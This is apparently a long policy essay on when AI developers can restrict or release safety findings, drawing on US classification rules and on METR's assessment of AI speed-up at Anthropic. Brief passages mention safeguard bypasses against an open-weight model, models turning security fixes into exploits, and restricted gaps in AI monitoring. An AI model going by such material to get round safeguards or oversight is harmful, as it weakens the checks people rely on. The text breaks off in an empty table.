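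The small number of challenges may understate how many staff disagreed with markings, because challenging a marking takes time and brings little reward, and the count leaves out informal questions, which the rules encourage. A challenge can be useful even when it fails. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel considered one from someone with access to classified information at the National Security Agency. The panel agreed with the agency that the information was classified, but told it to mark the information in smaller portions.

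### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts, so a document can have every paragraph marked unclassified and its cover marked Secret. The document must explain when the combination is sensitive, so that later writers know they can still use the paragraphs separately. If the combination reveals something that no guide covers, an official with original classification authority must decide whether to classify it.

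The argument for extending a restriction to other documents is that people can work out a secret from its parts. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used figures Anthropic had published about the second quarter of 2026 to model how much AI was speeding up the company's researchers. A developer that withholds its exact speed-up could therefore reveal it by publishing enough related numbers in one place. But such inferences are often uncertain, and Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

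The power to restrict compilations is easy to abuse because almost any collection of facts reveals more than its parts. Critics often work by combining facts. If an employee puts three harmless figures together to show that a company has crossed its own safety threshold, the company could call the result a sensitive compilation. Restricting a compilation also achieves little if all the facts are already public, as the government found when amateurs pieced together the design of a hydrogen bomb.

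A company should therefore have to name the new fact that a combination reveals. It has no reason to restrict the combination unless its guide would restrict that fact on its own. Even then, leaving out one part of the combination may be enough to protect the fact.

### One number in four documents

The imaginary developer in the sample risk report withheld its exact estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Suppose the estimate is 1.9 times. The company's guide could have this entry:

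> We restrict the exact estimate of how much AI speeds up our research as a whole, along with the task-by-task data. Only senior research staff and our evaluator can read this material, because the data could help other developers automate the same work and we would lose a commercial advantage by releasing it. The range of 1.5 to 2.5 times, the threshold of 3 times, our general method, and criticism of that method are public. Our chief scientist made this decision, and it is due for review by June 1, 2027.

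In January 2027 a manager writes a ten-page memo on testing the next model. One sentence gives the estimate, and another quotes a question from the company's biology test, which stays restricted until a review on December 1, 2027. Other staff then draw on the memo.

| Document | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | All ten pages stay restricted until December, and only people allowed to see both items can read them | Paragraph marks let the engineers running the tests read everything else |
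| System card for the new model | The writer can't tell which parts of the memo are restricted, and leaves out everything about speed-up | The writer uses the unrestricted paragraphs and repeats the published range |
| Evaluator's report | The company redacts every passage about speed-up | The company checks the guide and redacts only the estimate and the task data |
| Filing with a state regulator | A lawyer sees a restriction with no reason and calls the estimate a trade secret | The source list leads the lawyer to the guide, and the filing gives both the safety reason and the commercial one |

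An engineer who finds a whole page restricted because of one number has the right to challenge the marks, and the manager can correct them. If the chief scientist decides in June to publish the estimate, the source lists also show which documents need new marks. The biology question stays restricted until December, but it no longer delays the release of the estimate.

The reason for a restriction matters most for the evaluator's report. Task-by-task data might help a competitor, but a complaint that the company surveyed too few people would not. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is a real parallel. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions. METR could publish those objections although the underlying evidence was not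 public. It also said it tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, which gives readers some of the benefits of a source list.

The guide also has to define its terms. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. An Anthropic system card gave a median self-reported speed-up of two times among heavy users, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because people's own tasks can speed up more than the whole company's research does. A guide that restricted "speed-up" without saying which kind would lead one writer to withhold a figure that another had already published.

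### Documents drafted by AI

AI systems could copy restrictions much faster than people do. Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, according to Benzinga, and companies can use the same models to summarise meetings and draft reports. A person writing a memo might consult three restricted documents, but a model with access to a whole archive might read 300, and its summary could inherit the restrictions on all of them.

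Computer scientists have studied this problem in AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. The system labels each output at least as confidential as its most sensitive input, much as US rules do for documents. It applies the same rule to decisions that depend on restricted data. If an agent sends a warning only when a restricted figure exceeds 3, the warning is restricted too, because sending it reveals that the figure is above 3.

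The safest version of this approach labels a response according to everything the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges that this may be "overly conservative", since the model may have ignored most of the material. It describes an alternative in which software finds the messages that influenced a response and has the model rewrite it using only those. The new response is about as useful and may need less restriction. A developer could use this method to draft a public summary, but would have to trust the software to find the right messages.

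Another approach is to allow only approved parts of a restricted document into a public one. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for controlling what agents may do, includes an example in which a tool selects approved fields from a confidential report and labels the result public, while the original report stays confidential. The label is correct only if the tool leaves out the sensitive fields, because "changing a label does not remove secret content". The language can also require a review before the agent sends anything, but a recorded review does not prove that someone reviewed every input.

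Under a government rule, if a database can't determine the correct markings for search results, the results take the highest classification level in the database, and nobody may use them as a source for marking other documents. A developer could apply the second half of this rule to AI-written drafts. If a draft doesn't identify the restricted sources behind each paragraph, staff could read it, but they would have to check the guide for markings rather than copy the draft's.

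Software can also help people mark documents correctly. ISOO recommends tools that supply levels and sources from a prepared list and help users mark emails. A developer could also use a model to compare each restricted paragraph with the guide and flag missing sources, wrong dates and paragraphs that match no entry. This would catch many copying errors, but it would also apply a bad entry consistently, so people would still need to challenge the guide.

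### Are companies too small and fast for written guides?

A developer might object that guides suit large bureaucracies with old secrets, and that a company releasing a new model every few months would spend more time updating a guide than using it. There is some evidence for this. One agency that ISOO inspected in 2024 was notably unprepared for the inspection, and had a single small team with high staff turnover running four security programmes. An AI company that gave a long guide to one overworked employee could easily be just as unprepared.

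Private companies already manage much of the work of carrying restrictions from one document to another. The contractor rules in the eCFR require companies that handle US government secrets to attach source lists, carry end dates forward to new documents, and train the people who mark documents at least every two years. These contractors have an advantage over an AI developer because the government normally gives them the guidance to follow.

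Research organisations can also update their guides quickly. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, reviewed its guides twice a year, according to its parent office, ODNI. ISOO called this the strongest commitment to accurate and current guidance it had seen in the executive branch.

An AI company's guide could be much shorter than an agency's. The sample risk report needs only three entries, and a company with 40 restricted subjects could fit its guide on a few pages. A researcher with a paper due tomorrow can look up an entry in a minute instead of waiting for a lawyer.

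Unexpected findings are harder, since no guide will cover them. The company needs a named person who can decide on such a finding within a few days and add the decision to the guide, so that the next writer doesn't have to ask.

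## When a restriction should end

A classification guide lists what each restriction covers and when it ends. Since 1995, the US government has had a timetable for releasing old secrets, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadlines. An AI developer has fewer and newer secrets, but it also has to predict how quickly a finding will stop being dangerous.

### Four ways to end a restriction

A restriction can end in four ways:

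- On a date: the information becomes public on a set day unless someone justifies keeping it secret.
- After an event, or release trigger, such as engineers installing a fix or a rival publishing the same result.
- On request: someone asks for a review, and the reviewer finds that the restriction is no longer justified.
- By discretion: a person in charge releases the information although no rule requires it.

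A fixed end date is the only way of ending a restriction that still works if everyone forgets about the document. If the restriction ends when a particular event occurs, someone has to notice the event. If it ends through a requested review, people can't make the request for a document they have never heard of. If it ends at a manager's discretion, the manager may gain nothing from releasing the document. However, someone has to choose a fixed date at the start, when they know least about how the danger will develop.

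US officials use all four under the Obama administration's executive order. They set a date or event that ends a restriction, and members of the public can request a review, though an agency that reviewed the same record in the past two years does not have to do so again. In exceptional cases, an agency head can release information that still meets the standard for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the damage. Nobody can go to court to enforce this provision.

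Under the order, a leak does not trigger declassification, because an official release would confirm what an adversary might only suspect. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to a rumour about an unreleased model. It has much less reason to keep restricting a method that a rival has published and others have reproduced, since an attacker can get it elsewhere.

### The American timetable

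Officials choose the date when a restriction ends, and the default is ten years. There is also a general limit: a record is declassified automatically at the end of the year in which it turns 25, even if nobody has reviewed it.

The limit applies only to records that archivists consider permanently valuable, which are about 8% of classified records according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013). Other records can stay secret until the agency destroys them. The timetable does not cover nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act.

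| Age of the record | What happens | What can stay secret for longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Protection ends if the official set no other date | Information that the official marked for up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Automatic declassification | Information covered by one of nine exemptions |
| 50 years | Automatic declassification of most exempt records | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other information in extraordinary cases |
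| 75 years | Automatic declassification of what is left | Specific information that the interagency appeals panel agrees to protect |

The nine exemptions at 25 years cover information such as intelligence methods still in use, active war plans, current weaknesses in infrastructure, and anything that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. An agency that wants an exemption must notify the panel at least a year ahead, describe the information, explain why it still needs protection, and propose a new date or an event that others can verify. The panel can refuse or choose an earlier date.

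Agencies can also ask the panel for permission to write an exemption into a classification guide. A new document can then stay secret for up to 50 years after its creation (ISOO, 2025). The 25-year limit is useful because someone has to justify further secrecy when they can see what danger remains, and these exemptions give up much of that benefit. Agencies still use them, and ISOO (2026) issued a new list in August.

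Many records contain information from several agencies. Each agency decides only whether to declassify its own information, so reviewers refer the record to every agency concerned. If the National Declassification Center, a joint office at the National Archives, refers a record and an agency doesn't decide within a year, that agency's information is automatically declassified. Some other referrals have a three-year limit. An AI evaluator whose report covers several companies' models could use a similar rule with a much shorter deadline, so that the slowest company could not hold up publication.

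### What the timetable achieved

Most classified records stayed secret indefinitely until President Clinton's 1995 order introduced automatic declassification. Agencies reported declassifying about 1.3 billion of the roughly 2.5 billion pages the order covered by 2011. David doubts the count because some agencies probably included pages that had never been secret, and several may have counted the same document after each cleared its own part. But earlier methods had released records only in small quantities, so automatic declassification clearly made a difference.

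Presidents also repeatedly postponed the deadline. Agencies originally had until April 2000 to deal with records from before 1975. Clinton postponed this to 2001, or 2003 for records involving more than one agency, and President George W. Bush then postponed it to the end of 2006. Bush's order also added four reasons for delay, which agencies could combine. In David's example, a roll of Army microfilm from 1962 got five extra years because it was microfilm and three more because it contained State Department information, so it came due in 2014 instead of 2006.

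Congress slowed the work further in 1998, after reviewers accidentally released some nuclear secrets. Under the Kyl-Lott amendment, agencies must check a series of files page by page unless they certify that it is highly unlikely to contain nuclear weapons information. They seem to have certified very few. When the National Declassification Center opened, it had until the end of 2013 to clear a backlog of 361 million pages. By the end of 2012, it had finished with 94 million pages and released 57 million of them. About half of the rest still needed the nuclear check, a review by other agencies, or both. The center expected to miss its deadline, mainly because of the nuclear check.

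The danger was real, since nobody can take back a published weapon design. But the amendment made the slowest kind of review the default, even for files unlikely to contain nuclear secrets.

Agencies also exempted whole series of files without reading each document. In 1998 the White House exempted 94.5 million pages at the CIA, or 60% of the CIA records the rule covered. The FBI obtained a permanent exemption for all its records in 1995 but stopped relying on it in 2006, after a preliminary review of the files showed that the FBI didn't need such a broad exemption.

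Most reviewers also worked on a pass-fail basis, withholding a whole document if a single word still needed protection. Only the CIA blacked out the sensitive parts and released the rest. Pass-fail review is faster, but it releases less. Even after a page is declassified, the public may not be able to read it. In 2007, archivists at the Reagan Library estimated that they would need a hundred years to process all their records with the staff and money they had.

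Hathaway quotes a former head of ISOO who concluded that the 25-year rule had become "enforced systematic review" rather than automatic release. He thought a 40-year limit would probably have allowed narrower exemptions. A shorter deadline applies to more information that is still dangerous, so agencies push harder for exemptions.

Hathaway nevertheless proposes a firm limit of ten years, with exceptions only for nuclear secrets and living informants. Agencies could request more time for other information, but an independent board that included historians and journalists would decide. Without the board, agencies could grant their own extensions and would probably turn the ten-year rule into another long review. An AI company with deadlines of a few months would have the same problem if the people who restricted a finding could also extend the restriction.

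### The 9/11 records

Government records from September 2001 reach the 25-year limit at the end of December 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board complained in May that two important sets of papers about the attacks were still secret. One, prepared for the 9/11 Commission, summarizes in 7,000 words what intelligence agencies told the president about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. The other contains 17 transcripts of the commission's interviews with the president, the vice president, senior officials and experts.

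The commission itself wanted these papers released. The Board thinks keeping them secret for so long "raises serious concerns about transparency, accountability, and public trust". It presents the case as a sign that the whole system needs modernisation and more resources.

More resources would help with millions of old emails, but they would probably help less with the summary, which an official could read in under an hour. It is presumably harder to release because it condenses some of the government's most closely guarded reports and several agencies have a say in the decision. The 25-year limit doesn't force a quick decision either. The commission published its report in 2004, so papers it created that year don't turn 25 until 2029, and agencies could still seek exemptions. A developer that sets only a distant final date could similarly keep an important finding secret long after people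 needed it.

### Reviewing records with AI

The amount of digital material is growing much faster than the number of reviewers. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) cites figures from the Public Interest Declassification Board showing that President Clinton's library holds 4 terabytes of digital records and President Obama's holds 250. The State Department has responded by training AI models on its human reviewers' past decisions and using them to review diplomatic cables. By the summer of 2024, the department had used its tool to review more than 450,000 cables and had finished the 1998 cables in record time.

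Klein calls the results impressive but gives no accuracy figure. One overall figure wouldn't be enough, because the tool can either release a dangerous cable or withhold a harmless one. If it wrongly cleared 1% of 450,000 cables, it would release 4,500 that should have stayed secret. And if reviewers used to withhold too much, a model trained on their decisions could match those decisions almost every time and still withhold too much.

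Other agencies are trying similar tools. The Board saw demonstrations at the CIA in July 2025, and a University of Maryland laboratory told the Board about tests of AI models on real data.

Klein mainly worries that adversaries have AI too. Language models learn by predicting missing text, which is close to guessing what is behind a redaction. The surrounding sentences offer clues, and the size of a black box shows roughly how long the hidden passage is. An adversary could train a model on stolen documents, or on documents that the government released first with redactions and later without them. The model could then search thousands of releases for patterns that a human analyst would miss.

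Klein bases this argument on how the models work and reports no experiment that tests it. The argument has probably become stronger since 2024 as models have improved. He thinks the loss of public trust would be intolerable if the government released much less, so he suggests that agencies use their own models to attack a document before releasing it. He also recommends a Canadian practice of replacing sensitive text with a short description in square brackets, which hides the length of the original. The redaction notices in the sample risk report would also hide the original's length.

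An AI company can easily test whether a redaction works by giving its best model the redacted report and everything else the company has published, then asking the model to fill in the gaps. If the model recovers the withheld information, either the redaction was useless or the company has to remove something else. If the model fails, the company has learned only that the redaction works against current models.

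### A simple model of the release date

Suppose that a restriction prevents some harm each month, and that this amount falls by half every *k* months. If the restriction prevents h0 units of harm a month at the start, then after *t* months it prevents:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(−t/k)

Suppose also that publication would be worth a steady *s* units a month to defenders, researchers and critics. The company should keep the restriction while h(t) is greater than *s*, and release the finding when the two are equal. That happens at:

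t = k × log2(h0/s)

Suppose h0 is 8 and *s* is 1. The harm has to halve three times, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. The release date is 9 months away if the harm halves every 3 months, and 18 months away if it halves every 6 months. These numbers are invented, and a real company could only guess at its own.

The formula still helps a reviewer decide which estimate to argue about. Doubling the initial harm adds one half-life to the wait, while doubling the half-life doubles the wait. A uniform delay, such as the six months that Google DeepMind reportedly set for some papers, will therefore be too long for some findings and too short for others. If *h0* is no greater than *s*, the company should publish immediately.

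The formula also gives the net loss from guessing the half-life wrong. Suppose a company waits 18 months when the true half-life is 3 months. The extra 9 months reduce openness by 9 units and prevent about 3.8 units of harm, a net loss of 5.2. If the company instead releases after 9 months when the true half-life is 6 months, the public gains 9 units of openness but suffers about 15.8 units of harm, a net loss of 6.8. With these numbers, releasing too early is a little worse than releasing too late, but not by enough to justify delay whenever the company is unsure.

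### Where the model breaks down

Some information, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, could be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, so it makes no sense to set a release date for it. A company can schedule regular reviews instead. Only the working details need this treatment, and a score on a weapons-related test does not.

A finding can also become more dangerous over time. A technical description that only a few experts can use today may become useful to many more people once they have better AI tools. A finding that looks safe enough to release now could then become dangerous after publication, and a restriction with a preset end date could expire just as the risk increases. Reviewers should therefore consider what attackers could do with the finding and next year's models, and what defenders could do with those models, since better tools also help people find and fix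 weaknesses.

A company can extend a restriction, but it usually can't undo a release. US officials may reclassify released information only if they can reasonably recover it without attracting undue attention, which is rarely possible once it is online. Similarly, a laboratory can't enforce safeguards on model weights that people have already downloaded, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

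A company has a reason to wait before lifting a restriction if it will soon learn something important, such as whether a fix works. The mere possibility of learning something doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. Delay also has permanent effects, because a legislator who votes before a relevant finding is released can't go back and use it in that vote.

The model also assumes that openness is equally valuable every month, but a finding about an AI product is most useful while people are using that product. If the value of openness halves as fast as the harm does, the harm stays eight times as large as that value, and the formula never gives a release date. By the time the document is safe to publish, people may no longer be using the product. For such findings, it is better to look for a part that the company can release now than to wait for the whole document to become harmless.

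### How fast AI secrets lose their value

Nobody appears to have measured how long a safety finding stays sensitive. The closest evidence is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

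The gap depends on the subject and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in the UK government tests mentioned earlier, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to four to seven. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

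If the half-life equaled the gap, the formula would set release at about 9 months using Raschka's figure and about 18 to 21 months using Barry's. A company could therefore justify very different dates by choosing a convenient benchmark.

There are more basic reasons to treat the gap as only a rough proxy for how long a research secret lasts:

- A rival can match a model's score with a different method and never learn the secret.
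- A rival can learn the secret months before it finishes training a model that uses it.
- Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so a secret can be older than the public gap suggests.
- The gap measures when one group catches up. It does not measure when half of the harm has gone.

The gap between developers matters most for techniques that make models more capable. It is almost irrelevant to a hole in one company's monitoring, which stays dangerous until that company closes it, however quickly other developers improve. A restriction on information about such a hole is better tied to a trigger, such as the hole being closed, than to a date based on model scores.

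### Deadlines in software security

A well-known custom in software security combines a trigger with a date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team usually publishes anyway. Without a deadline, a maker that didn't want to spend money on a fix could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

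In 2025 the team also began announcing new reports within about a week. The announcements name the product and the deadline but give no technical details. Users learn that a problem exists and can see whether the maker meets the deadline.

AI has made the period between a security fix's publication and its installation more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could work out flaws in the Firefox browser using only fixes that Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. In these attacks, loading a web page could be enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

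A company should therefore end a restriction once users have installed the fix, rather than when it publishes the fix. The experiment also shows that withholding a written description gains little time if the public code already reveals the flaw.

Developers whose AI models run on their own servers could publish soon after fixing a weakness, as long as other developers with the same weakness had been given time to act. A 90-day limit would be a reasonable default for that warning period, though the figure isn't based on evidence about AI. If a weakness had no fix after 90 days, the company could disclose that it exists and how often attacks using it succeed, but keep the exact prompts private. Customers would then know about the risk without receiving instructions for an attack.

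### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a related decision in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company expected other models to gain this ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic limited the model to trusted organisations through the Project Glasswing programme, and these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

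In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks and which anyone could download. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class with safeguards, and defenders had about four months before attackers could download something similar.

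Some commentators thought the restriction was already pointless. Uren argued in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that freely available models had caught up too far for the debate to matter. GLM-5.3 came out about two months later, so defenders may have had more time than he expected. But the 10,000 vulnerabilities are only the flaws that defenders found, and the benefit of the head start depends on how many of them software makers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before August.

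Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's June release added less danger than Z.ai's August release, even though both models had powerful cyber abilities.

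The case concerns access to a model, which a company can keep supervising after release in a way it can't supervise a published paper. For a dangerous finding, the nearest equivalent is to give defenders the details first, publish a summary soon afterwards, and publish the details once defenders have acted.

### End dates for the sample report

AI companies can commit publicly to a release date. When the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it promised to release the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Raschka lists November 4 as the day they came out. The wait was only 12 days and had little to do with safety, but anyone could check whether Moonshot kept its promise.

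The imaginary developer's risk report of December 1, 2026 has review dates for its three restricted items. A review can lead to another extension, so the company also has to decide what would end each restriction and what happens if nobody decides.

| Item | What ends the restriction | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|
| Headline biology result | Already public | Not applicable |
| Biology test questions | The company stops using the test and a reviewer clears each question | All questions stay restricted, and the company announces that it missed the review due on December 1, 2027 |
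| Exact estimate of research speed-up | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the estimate reaches the safety threshold of 3 times | The estimate becomes public |
| Task-by-task data behind the estimate | September 1, 2027, or earlier if competitors publish similar data | The data becomes public |
| Gaps in monitoring | Engineers close the gap and the evaluator confirms it | On March 1, 2027, the company announces that the gap is still open |
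| Monitoring instructions and settings | 30 days after the company replaces them, if the new ones are different enough | They stay restricted, and the company announces that it missed the review due on March 1, 2027 |
| Failed safety method | Already public | Not applicable |

The speed-up dates come from the formula, again with invented numbers. The company assumes that the harm from helping competitors halves every 3 months and that openness is worth 1 unit a month. It puts the initial harm at 4 units for the estimate and 8 for the detailed data, since a single number doesn't help a competitor much. The company therefore releases the estimate after 6 months and the data after 9. The review on June 1 covers both, and anyone who wants an extension has to give a new reason and a new date.

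The biology questions have no automatic release date because some of them may always be dangerous. When the company stops using the test, a reviewer can release the harmless questions and keep the dangerous ones restricted.

It would also be unsafe to lift the restriction on the monitoring gaps by date alone, because a thief could exploit an open gap in March as easily as in December. But without a deadline, the company could leave a gap open and cite the danger to justify continued secrecy. The public would learn from the March 1 announcement that the problem remains, but not how to exploit it.

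## What withholding costs outside scrutiny

Even a restriction with a sensible end date does some harm until then, because it stops people outside the company from doing useful work. They may be unable to check a claim, such as that a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's research, or to build on a method, such as a new way to catch a model that lies. They may also be unable to tell whether the company has crossed a risk threshold, a level of danger at which it has promised to take further precautions.

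These losses can occur separately. A developer might publish a training method in full without revealing whether its own models had crossed a threshold. It might also announce that a model had crossed one and keep the evidence secret, which would warn the public but give outsiders nothing to check.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented case is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

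METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

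Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR measured the pace partly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Uncertainty |
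|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | Neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised the team |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR had two explanations for the lower figure |

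One explanation for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

### What readers had to take on trust

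Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish the index scores, including some from unreleased models, and findings from interviews and an informal staff poll. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but could not describe lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

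Readers can follow the benchmark argument, but on its own it supports anything from almost no speed-up to nearly a threefold one. METR settled on about twofold partly because of evidence readers cannot see. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

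Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power for experiments will soon slow Anthropic down cannot find out how METR dealt with that possibility.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater obstacle to outside scrutiny. An honest evaluator can report a clear measurement in a sentence, but other specialists might interpret ambiguous data differently and be right. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

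Outsiders drew large conclusions from the assessment anyway. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used METR's figures to calculate that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

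Cotra used the estimate to work out how much AI must be helping individual researchers:

1. The pace of progress depends on growth in training compute and on better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.
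3. New methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today may be about ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. In the staff poll, people at Anthropic said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. The second step also squares the starting estimate, which magnifies any error in it. If better methods were arriving only 1.5 times as fast, that step would give a labour speed-up of 2.25 times. An outsider would need the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted in order to reduce this uncertainty.

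News coverage can also leave out the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that development was happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but METR's range was 1.3 to 3 and covered only one kind of task.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible for the estimates of algorithmic progress, since a rival that knew which changes had helped most could focus on those. It is less clear that a general description of the bottlenecks would help much.

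Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. On December 4, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before further training turns them into assistants. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that he was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's curve in November and suggested using the measure to set limits on development. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. METR had seen measurements from pretraining, though it is unclear whether they included this curve. Both companies evidently decided that shared limits were worth some loss of secrecy, and the same reasoning could apply to some of the evidence in METR's assessment.

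### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

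The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other resources.

METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could agree that the risk from the mid-July models was low and still find it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning, meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

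An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The policy also counts expected progress, so a company slightly below two and still accelerating could meet the first condition. METR could therefore think that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold without showing that it was above two.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Rivals could have learned little from this information, because it contained no technique and they already knew that the research was significantly faster. Concern about speeding up rivals is therefore a poor reason to omit it. A developer that close to its threshold should at least tell the public that it may have crossed it.

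In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, about three months after the August report, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

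Cotra and Anthropic may also have used different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress may have been slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. A company could then be moving at twice its average pace but less than twice its fastest. Outsiders would need the underlying data to settle this.

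### Reviews that lost less to redaction

Redactions have usually mattered less in METR's reviews. The earliest of Anthropic's risk reports that METR reviewed was a 2025 pilot about sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR has since covered a wider range of subjects:

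| Subject of METR's work | Date | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|
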